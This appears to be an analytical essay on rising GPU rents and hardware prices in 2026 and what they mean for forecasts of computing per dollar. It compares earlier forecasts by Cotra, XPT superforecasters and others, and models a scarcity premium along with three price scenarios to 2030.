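Renters paid 39% more for an H200 than for an H100, although the H200 is no faster at arithmetic. They were paying for its memory, which has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity. Across the three chips, rent per unit of bandwidth varies much less than rent per unit of arithmetic. Three chips on one day are weak evidence, but this is the pattern we would expect if most renters were generating text, which is often limited by memory. By late November, the H200's premium had grown to 133% by the EconoTimes figures ($6.88 against $2.95). That is far more than its extra memory can explain, so the H200 may have become hard to find.

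For January, the B200's rent on Ornn's index has to be inferred. Tunguz puts it at $2.31 in early March, and if that was the low point, 23% below January, the January rent was about $3.00. The B200's rent per 1,000 TFLOP/s therefore rose from about $1.33 in January to $3.00 in September. Silicon Data's index had a much higher B200 rent in January, so its rise is smaller:

| Rent per 1,000 TFLOP/s, Silicon Data | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
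| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | just under $2.00 | nearly $3.00 | up about 50% |
| B200 | about $2.20 | $2.44 to $2.58 | up 11% to 17% |

The two indexes put the January rent of the same chip at $3 and nearly $5, so a precise growth rate for 2026 would be unreliable. Both show that computing became more expensive to rent. On Silicon Data's figures, even someone who moved from H100s in January to B200s in August paid about a quarter more per operation. If the cost per operation had followed Moore's law, it would have fallen by nearly a fifth in those seven months.

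### Memory and purchase prices

The clearest public example of rising purchase prices is the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card from the Blackwell generation. It cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 and $13,250 earlier in 2026, and by August Nvidia's US shop listed it at $16,000, according to The New Indian Express. The card hadn't changed, so a dollar bought 46% less computing than at launch.

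Used chips have also held their value. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the H100 has kept nearly 80% of its original value. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists asking prices for eight-GPU servers of $40,555 per GPU for a new H100 server and $30,750 per GPU for a refurbished one.

Memory prices rose faster than chip prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices were on track to reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5, the low-power memory used in phones and some servers, and about five times for DDR5, used in PCs and servers. An earlier issue of a16z's *Charts of the Week* reports that monthly DRAM contract prices had more than tripled by March, while US producer prices for computers rose by about 25%.

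That made phones and PCs more expensive to build, so analysts expected phone sales to fall. Gaming graphics cards also became more expensive. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* relays a report that the factories making cards for Gigabyte and Asus raised most of their prices in November, adding 1,000 yuan (about $150) to the price of the RTX 5080. TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

Scarcity can add a large premium when supply is nearly cut off, as in China. A B300 system that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for 18.5 million yuan in October, more than four times as much, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITHome.

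### How new chips can offer more per dollar while old ones get dearer

From 2023 to 2025, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew mainly because buyers moved to better chips, and it can keep growing this way even while the price of each chip rises. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 one year and $36,000 the next, and a new chip that is 2.25 times as fast goes on sale in the second year for $54,000. Buyers who switch to the new chip get 25% more computing per dollar than they did the year before, even though the old chip's price rose 20%.

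The server prices that Hashrate Index tracks show this pattern. A new B300 server costs $68,035 per GPU, 1.68 times as much as a new H100 server, but its GPUs are 2.25 times as fast at 16 bits, so the buyer gets 34% more speed per dollar. Per 1,000 TFLOP/s, the B300 server costs about $30,200 and a refurbished H100 server costs $30,750, so a buyer would be almost indifferent between the two.

When new chips become scarce and more expensive, the prices of old chips rise too. Buyers who can't get a B300 bid for H100s until a given amount of computing costs about the same on either chip. New chips can keep improving on old ones while all prices rise, but buyers get the improvement only after the new chips are delivered. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis reported waits until June or July for new Blackwell systems, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or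 September.

### Why rents rose

#### Demand from AI agents

The timing fits a surge in demand. OpenAI's customers used 6 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in about the same period. Much of the growth came from agents, which use far more tokens than a chatbot. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) argues that older GPUs would rent for a lot less without coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

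Tunguz finds that jumps in B200 rental prices coincided with or followed major model releases. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because AI companies release models so often that almost any jump would fall near a release.

Customers also seem able to pay more. SemiAnalysis says AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, and concludes that rents could rise a long way before demand drops. SemiAnalysis is a heavy user of these tools and also helps arrange GPU rentals, but customers did keep buying as rents rose. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May and that this had increased usage and chip demand. Token prices can fall while rents rise if better software gets many more tokens out of each GPU.

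Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, increased demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, which gives owners of older GPUs something profitable to run. Ornn sells rental data and has an interest in an active market, but SemiAnalysis also names open models as a source of demand for H100s.

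#### Memory costs

More expensive memory raises the cost of a new server, which raises what people will pay for an existing one, but the direct effect is too small to explain the rise in rents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose by $0.95 an hour. Over five years, that adds up to more than $41,000 per GPU, which is more than the GPU and its share of the server originally cost. If memory added $10,000 per GPU to the cost of a server, the hourly cost over five years would rise by only about $0.23.

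An indirect effect may have mattered more. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations, which kept GPUs off the rental market just as demand rose sharply.

Payback times help separate the effect of higher costs on rents from the effect of scarcity. If higher costs fully explained the increase, rents would rise only in line with purchase prices, and a GPU would take as long as before to pay for itself. At EconoTimes' November rent of $10.85 an hour, a B300 in constant use would earn back Hashrate Index's purchase price of $68,035 in under nine months, before running costs. Few owners earn that rate all year, but renters wouldn't pay it at all if there were enough chips.

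#### Electricity

IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames the shortage on a lack of electricity, saying companies can't switch on the GPUs they already have. Waiting for power and finished buildings clearly delays some projects, and Patel mentions data-centre delays at several large providers.

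Chips as well as power must have been scarce in 2026, because purchase prices rose and H100s stayed in demand. If power had been the main limit, unused chips would have piled up and their purchase prices would have fallen. Owners would also have unplugged H100s to make room for newer GPUs, which do more work per watt, and renters would have had less reason to bid for the old ones.

#### Credit

Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy GPUs, using long contracts with AI companies as security. Higher interest rates have little direct effect on rents. An increase from 10% to 15% would add $0.09 an hour for the H100 in the earlier breakdown. Lenders have more effect by limiting how many chips companies can buy. Patel recalls that for about four months in late 2025, suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. They changed their minds after it announced that it had raised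 $110 billion. If this delayed orders, it reduced capacity in 2026 and was followed by a rush of demand from companies with new funding.

#### A thin market

Long contracts leave few GPUs available at short notice. Patel says more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing is under contracts longer than three years. If 90% of all GPUs are under long contracts, extra demand equal to 3% of the total is 30% of what remains, so short-term rents can jump. That probably explains much of the spike and drop in Ornn's index in May. CF Benchmarks (2026) says H100 rentals have no widely established reference price. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily price assessments for this reason.

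It doesn't explain the rise in longer contracts. Patel knew of AI labs paying as much as $2.40 an hour to keep H100s for another two or three years. If those labs had expected rents to fall at the pace of Moore's law, a fair price would have averaged about $1.75 an hour over three years. By November, Kress said, some multiyear renewals of H100-generation GPUs cost up to twice the original rate. Nvidia benefits if customers believe this, but SemiAnalysis had independently found customers renewing at the full original rate in the spring.

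The best explanation for most of the rise is therefore that demand grew faster than chipmakers could add capacity. The other factors made the shortage worse or short-term rents more volatile.

### The case that this is an ordinary cycle

Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares GPUs to the fibre-optic cables of around 2000, when telecoms companies laid more than customers needed and prices collapsed. He warns that GPU rents would go into "freefall" if supply overtook demand. The investor Michael Burry agrees. He has long argued that cloud companies overstate their profits by overestimating how long their chips will stay useful.

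Once a company has bought a GPU, it is better off renting it out at any price above the running cost than leaving it idle. Electricity for an H100 probably costs 10 to 15 cents an hour, so in a glut rents could fall far below the $1.40 an hour that covers the purchase. Something like this happened after the first H100 shortage, when short-term rents fell from over $8 an hour to under $3 in about two years. Nvidia's gross margin also dropped from 64.9% to 56.9% in its 2023 financial year, when demand for its chips weakened.

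Many owners couldn't absorb such a fall. Blockworks cites the analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while depreciation was $21 billion. Investors had started to worry by October, when shares in neoclouds with heavy debt fell sharply even though rents were rising.

None of this shows that a glut has begun. Kress said in November that the cloud companies' Nvidia GPUs were all in use, and new chip factories won't add much supply before 2027 or 2028. In the last full week of November, the B300's rent fell by 5.7%, possibly because renters expected more supply, but the B200's rose by 4.7%. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors declined to fund GPU-trading startups because they couldn't tell whether the shortage would last.

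Past shortages of graphics cards and memory suggest that the current shortage will end, because high prices eventually bring more supply or drive buyers away. It is much harder to predict from them when that will happen. Demand for graphics cards collapsed when cryptocurrency mining became unprofitable, and AI demand could fall just as quickly if agents disappoint customers. If agents keep finding profitable work, demand for chips could still exceed supply even after new factories open.

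## What this means for price forecasts

Most published forecasts assume the price of computing changes at a single rate, and they often don't allow for shortages. This works well enough over decades, but the forecasts can be off by a year or more when chips are scarce.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's 2020 report had computation per dollar double every 2.5 years and then level off. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the improvements she could foresee over about 20 years:

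- a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors
- a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning
- a factor of 8 from cheaper production and lower prices, once chip designs stop changing so fast

Together these factors give a 144-fold improvement over 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Doubling every 2.5 years would give 256-fold over that period, so she was also counting on some improvements that nobody could name yet. The gains from design came early, and number formats have shrunk below the 8 bits she had in mind. Little of the factor of 8 has been realized, because chips are still changing quickly and Nvidia's margin is still very high.

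Cotra called her hardware price forecasts the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and she trusted them only until about 2040. In 2022 she raised her starting level, the estimate for 2025, from 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18. The A100 offered two or three times the performance per dollar of the chip she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were getting more of the theoretical speed out of their chips.

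In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that computation per dollar doubles every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Their question was narrower, covering only the lowest retail price of computing on a widely used processor, so they left out some of the gains specific to machine learning that Cotra had counted.

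The forecasters also worked from poor data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article. As a result, some predicted future prices that were worse than those already available.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of that shift than slower growth in computing per dollar.

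#### The case for an accelerating trend

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, argues that both forecasts are far too slow. It extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that starts in 1900 and runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to modern chips. The doubling time for price-performance on this chart keeps shrinking, and was about 0.93 years by 2023. Each technology improves slowly at first, speeds up and then flattens out, so a trend fitted only to GPUs would miss the jump to whatever replaces them. The post projects roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

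The curve was fitted by eye, and the thousandfold figure depends on the doubling time getting shorter still. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives only about 184-fold.

A former chip designer replied that progress had been slowing. By his count, computing per dollar improved a hundredfold in the 6 years from 1997, but the next hundredfold improvement took 9 years and the one after that took 11. Others cited the physical limits on shrinking transistors. The post's author answered that the argument was mainly about economics, since chips can become cheaper even if they don't become faster. The author also suggested that growing demand for AI might push prices down, but in 2026 it pushed them up. Mass production could still lower prices over a decade, though much of the reduction would have to come from a one-time fall in sellers' margins.

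#### The score so far

Epoch AI's quarterly averages, described earlier, allow a rough comparison. They rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025:

| Forecast | Doubling time | Implied gain over the same 2¾ years | Implied gain from 2025 to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating trend | 0.93 years and shrinking | at least 7.8-fold | at least 41-fold |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 2.6-fold | 5.7-fold |
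| Cotra | 2.5 years | 2.1-fold | 4-fold |
| XPT superforecasters | 4.1 years | 1.6-fold | 2.3-fold |

The Moore's law forecast was the most accurate, and Cotra's came close. The accelerating trend overshot threefold. The superforecasters predicted progress that was too slow, although their forecast runs to 2050 and three years is too short to judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that XPT participants also underestimated AI progress more generally, and that superforecasters gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that language models reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems.

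It is harder to score the forecasts of how much computation a dollar would buy in a given year, because the answer depends on the buyer. The figures below assume 16-bit arithmetic, three years of service and a third of the theoretical speed:

| | Operations per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 |
| XPT median for the end of 2024 | 7 × 10^17 |
| H100 at $30,000 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
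| B200 at $35,000 | 2.0 × 10^18 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 |
| TPU v6e at what Google pays | 7.1 × 10^18 |

The last chip's figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that it offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, the most of any chip in Epoch's data. Cotra's first forecast was too low for all three chips, and her second falls between what Google gets and what Nvidia's customers get. At the 50% utilisation she assumed by then, a B200 delivers 3.0 × 10^18, fairly close to her figure.

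Hadshar wrote in 2023 that Cotra's forecast would "necessarily" prove more accurate than the superforecasters', because both already looked wrong compared with Epoch's estimate at the time. That is probably right, but it is necessarily true only if computing never becomes more expensive. Renters in 2026 paid more per operation as the year went on, so for that year alone every forecast in the first table was too optimistic.

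### Forecasting the trend and the premium separately

Astral Codex Ten quotes a criticism of Cotra's model by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He objected that the model gave price a single fixed doubling time, when it should have used a range that changes over time. A wider range would help, but it would still mix up slow changes in technology with fast changes in scarcity. A better approach is to forecast the two separately:

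price of computing = long-run trend price × (1 + scarcity premium)

The trend depends on chip design, manufacturing and normal profits, and changes over years. The premium depends on how far demand exceeds capacity. It can double within months, and can be negative when there are too many chips.

Suppose computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year on trend, and a shortage then adds 50% to the price. A budget that would have bought 150 units of computing now buys 100. To get back to 150, the buyer has to wait for the trend to deliver another 1.5-fold gain:

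delay = ln(1 + premium) ÷ ln(yearly gain) = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 1.2 years

The same premium costs more time when the trend is slow:

| Premium | Delay at 1.4-fold a year | At Cotra's 1.32-fold | At the XPT's 1.18-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 25% | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |

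A constant premium delays each gain in computing per dollar by the same amount of time, so the growth rate changes only while the premium is changing. If a 50% premium builds up within a year, computing per dollar falls by 7% that year even though the underlying trend hasn't changed. If the premium then fades over two years, computing per dollar grows by 71% a year. A forecaster who fitted a curve to either period would get the trend badly wrong.

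Most of the measured trends are based on prices that already included Nvidia's high margin, so a forecaster who starts from one of those trends shouldn't add the margin again. In such a forecast, a price includes a premium only if it is above the trend.

The premium also varies by buyer. A company that signed a three-year contract before the shortage pays no premium until it renews, while a startup renting by the hour pays the full premium. If a developer gets 80% of its computing at the trend price and the other 20% at double the trend price, its average cost is 20% above trend and the delay is about six months. The 2026 rise in H100 rents would therefore overstate the premium for most large AI developers.

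The two parts aren't fully independent, because high prices give chipmakers the money and motive to build factories and pay for research. But those investments take years to produce chips, so a forecast of two or three years can reasonably treat the parts as separate.

### When spending can't be multiplied by the price trend

The usual forecast multiplies growth in spending by growth in computing per dollar. This assumes that manufacturers can supply as much computing as the money would buy at the trend price.

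Suppose AI companies bought a million chips last year at $35,000 each, for $35 billion. This year they spend $105 billion, but factories can make only 1.8 million chips. The new chips are 1.4 times as fast and would have cost $35,000 on trend. Computation then grows by

1.8 × 1.4 = 2.5-fold

The companies still spend $105 billion, so they pay about $58,000 per chip, a premium of 67%. Each dollar buys 16% less computing than it did the year before. The usual forecast would give 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold growth in computing, because it counts the same dollars twice, once as paying the higher price and again as buying extra chips at the old price.

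In practice supply does respond somewhat. If G is growth in spending at trend prices, K is growth in planned chip output and e is the elasticity of supply beyond the plan, then

premium = (G ÷ K)^(1 ÷ (1 + e)) − 1

Here is what happens when spending grows twice as much as planned output:

| Elasticity of supply | Extra chips beyond the plan | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 64% |
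| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

The earlier estimates for AI's supply of single inputs ranged from under 0.1 to about 3. They don't carry over directly to finished chips, because the effect of a higher chip price depends on who gets the extra money. If Nvidia keeps it all as profit, its suppliers have no new reason to expand, but if Nvidia passes it on to them, even a modest rise in the chip's price could pay for a very large rise in the price of memory.

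The error matters most for forecasts of the whole industry. If one company doubles its budget while its rivals hold theirs steady, it can outbid them and get nearly twice as many chips. If all companies double their budgets, they mostly bid against each other. For forecasts of the largest training run, the size of the error is somewhere in between, because the companies that pay for such runs are a large part of the market.

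### Counting chips instead of dollars

Another way to avoid the error is to leave prices out. The LessWrong reader who debated the hardware trend with Vladimir Nesov, in the exchange described earlier, proposed this formula for a training run:

computation = speed per mm² of chip × mm² produced × share used in the run × length of the run

Multiplying operations per second per square millimetre by square millimetres and by seconds gives operations, so the units are consistent. A shortage enters the calculation only once, through the chip area that factories can produce. The *Takeoff speeds report* says in its footnote on chip prices that if heavy demand drives prices up, the supply of chips will be the main limit on how many AI systems can run.

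The reader proposed growth rates for the three years after the exchange and for the longer run, and Nesov gave his own using prices. Both held the length of a run constant:

| | Chip-based forecast | Price-based forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next three years | 1.35 (speed per area) × 1.65 (area) × 1.5 (share) ≈ 3.3-fold a year | 3.55-fold a year |
| 2028 to 2045 | 1.2 (speed per area) × 1.3 (area) ≈ 1.56-fold a year | 1.1 (spending) × 1.4 (computing per dollar) ≈ 1.54-fold a year |

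The two methods agree well. At these long-run rates, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 or 18 years, compared with Nesov's 22, which assumes flat spending. The reader was unsure of the long-run rates, however, and thought 1.2 × 1.2 per year was also possible, which would take about 21 years.

The near-term figure for area, 1.65, now looks high. When the reader chose it, he estimated that AI was using only 5% to 10% of TSMC's newest nodes, and it could take over spare capacity as fast as packaging and memory allowed. Under plans reported in late 2026, TSMC's packaging capacity would double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, or grow 1.41-fold a year. If chip area grows only that fast, the product falls from 3.3 to about 2.9.

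Comparing the two methods gives an estimate of the premium. If budgets grow as Nesov expected but chip supply allows only 2.9-fold growth, prices would have to rise 24% a year relative to trend, for a premium of about 54% after two years. Alternatively, budgets could grow more slowly, or the largest developer could take a bigger share. This estimate is very rough, but a forecaster can run the same check on any pair of forecasts. A large gap between them means that at least one is based on an impossible assumption.

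The chip-based formula also has weaknesses. It takes production as given, although chipmakers decide what to build based on what customers will pay for, so it would still predict a steady flow of chips after a collapse in spending. It also counts processor area, but memory or packaging may be what limits supply, in which case a forecaster would do better to count those.

The share of the world's chips used in a run is the weakest term in the formula. Companies keep it secret, and Nesov considered it close to meaningless for predicting what one company will do, since a company plans around its own budget rather than a target share. The share also can't grow for long. At 1.5-fold a year, it would go from 2% of the year's chips to all of them in less than ten years. Because the formula contains no prices, it can't show whether a run would make money.

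### Three paths to 2030

Computing prices could follow at least three paths from here. In the table, the long-run trend stays at 1.4-fold a year on every path, and the premium at the end of 2026 is 50%. Both numbers and the later premiums in brackets are illustrative. Prices are for a fixed amount of computing, with the trend price at the end of 2026 set to 100.

| End of year | Trend alone | Supply catches up | Shortage persists | Glut |
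| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 100 | 150 (+50%) | 150 (+50%) | 150 (+50%) |
| 2027 | 71 | 107 (+50%) | 143 (+100%) | 107 (+50%) |
| 2028 | 51 | 64 (+25%) | 102 (+100%) | 26 (−50%) |
| 2029 | 36 | 36 (0%) | 73 (+100%) | 18 (−50%) |
| 2030 | 26 | 26 (0%) | 52 (+100%) | 21 (−20%) |
| Average yearly gain in computing per dollar | 40% | 55% | 30% | 64% |

The average gain ranges from 30% to 64% a year, although the underlying technology improves at the same rate each time. Any trend measured from the 2026 shortage will have this problem. Even if the shortage persists, computing is much cheaper in 2030 than in 2026, because the improvement in chips outweighs the larger premium.

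**Supply catches up.** In this scenario, the new N3 fabs, memory lines and packaging plants open roughly on schedule in 2027 and 2028, and growth in AI demand slows to a pace they can match. Competition between chip suppliers also helps. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. One supplier can evidently grow very fast during a shortage, but with N3 capacity full, some of its wafers may otherwise have gone to other AI chips.

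**The shortage persists.** In this scenario, AI agents keep finding profitable work and demand keeps growing by about 80% a year. Chipmakers stay cautious about building, and the supply of ASML's lithography machines starts to limit chip production near the end of the decade. A war over Taiwan would affect prices similarly but much more suddenly. XPT teams named such a war as a reason that computing might not get cheaper as fast as Cotra expected.

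**Demand collapses.** AI agents disappoint customers, or lenders stop financing data centres, just as the new factories open. Owners then rent out chips for little more than the cost of running them, and Nvidia has to cut its margin. Computing becomes very cheap, but mostly because few companies want it, so a forecast that uses these prices shouldn't also assume boom-time budgets. The trend could also slow as research budgets shrink.

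Nesov used the dot-com crash to estimate how slowly spending might recover. The largest telecoms and internet projects around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. It took 25 years for the biggest technology companies to reach three or four times that amount, at about $80 billion a year each. He based his figure of 1.1-fold yearly growth in spending on this comparison. The figure is an average, since he expected a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

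Chip rents fall both when supply catches up with demand and when demand collapses, so falling rents alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Chip shipments are more informative. If supply is catching up, shipments keep rising and customers keep using the chips they buy. If demand is collapsing, customers cancel orders and chips sit idle.

#### How long forecasters expect the shortage to last

TrendForce forecasts that memory will stay scarce through 2027, and DIGITIMES' figures imply the same for packaging. JPMorgan forecasts that the shortage of advanced wafers will grow.

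These forecasts are stronger evidence about supply than about demand. Factories that companies haven't started building can't produce chips in 2027, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that more supply won't ease the shortage before 2028. But a fall in demand could end the shortage at any time, and these supply plans are little help in predicting one.

### The price of computing and the cost of a capability

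What many forecasters really want to know is how much it will cost to train or run a model of a given ability. That cost depends on algorithms as well as hardware prices:

cost of a capability = operations needed × price per operation

Better algorithms have recently done more to cut this cost than cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, or a halving every 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about threefold a year, or a halving every 7½ months. These estimates support each other less than their closeness suggests, because Epoch measured the computation needed for training, Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running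 models, and Amodei was guessing.

At threefold a year for algorithms and 1.4-fold for hardware, a given capability becomes 4.2 times cheaper each year. A 50% premium on hardware then delays it by

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 0.28 years

or between three and four months, compared with more than 14 months for computing itself. Even if hardware prices rose 50% in a year with no better chips, the capability would still cost half as much at the end of that year.

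According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was close on spending and on computation per dollar, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over ten years, that gap changes a forecast by a factor of about 4,000, while the difference between doubling times of 2 and 2.5 years changes it by a factor of two.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. That figure already includes the gains from algorithms, so multiplying it by a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

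Hardware prices still matter a lot to frontier AI companies. These companies usually spend the savings from better algorithms on more ambitious models, so they need at least as many chips as before.
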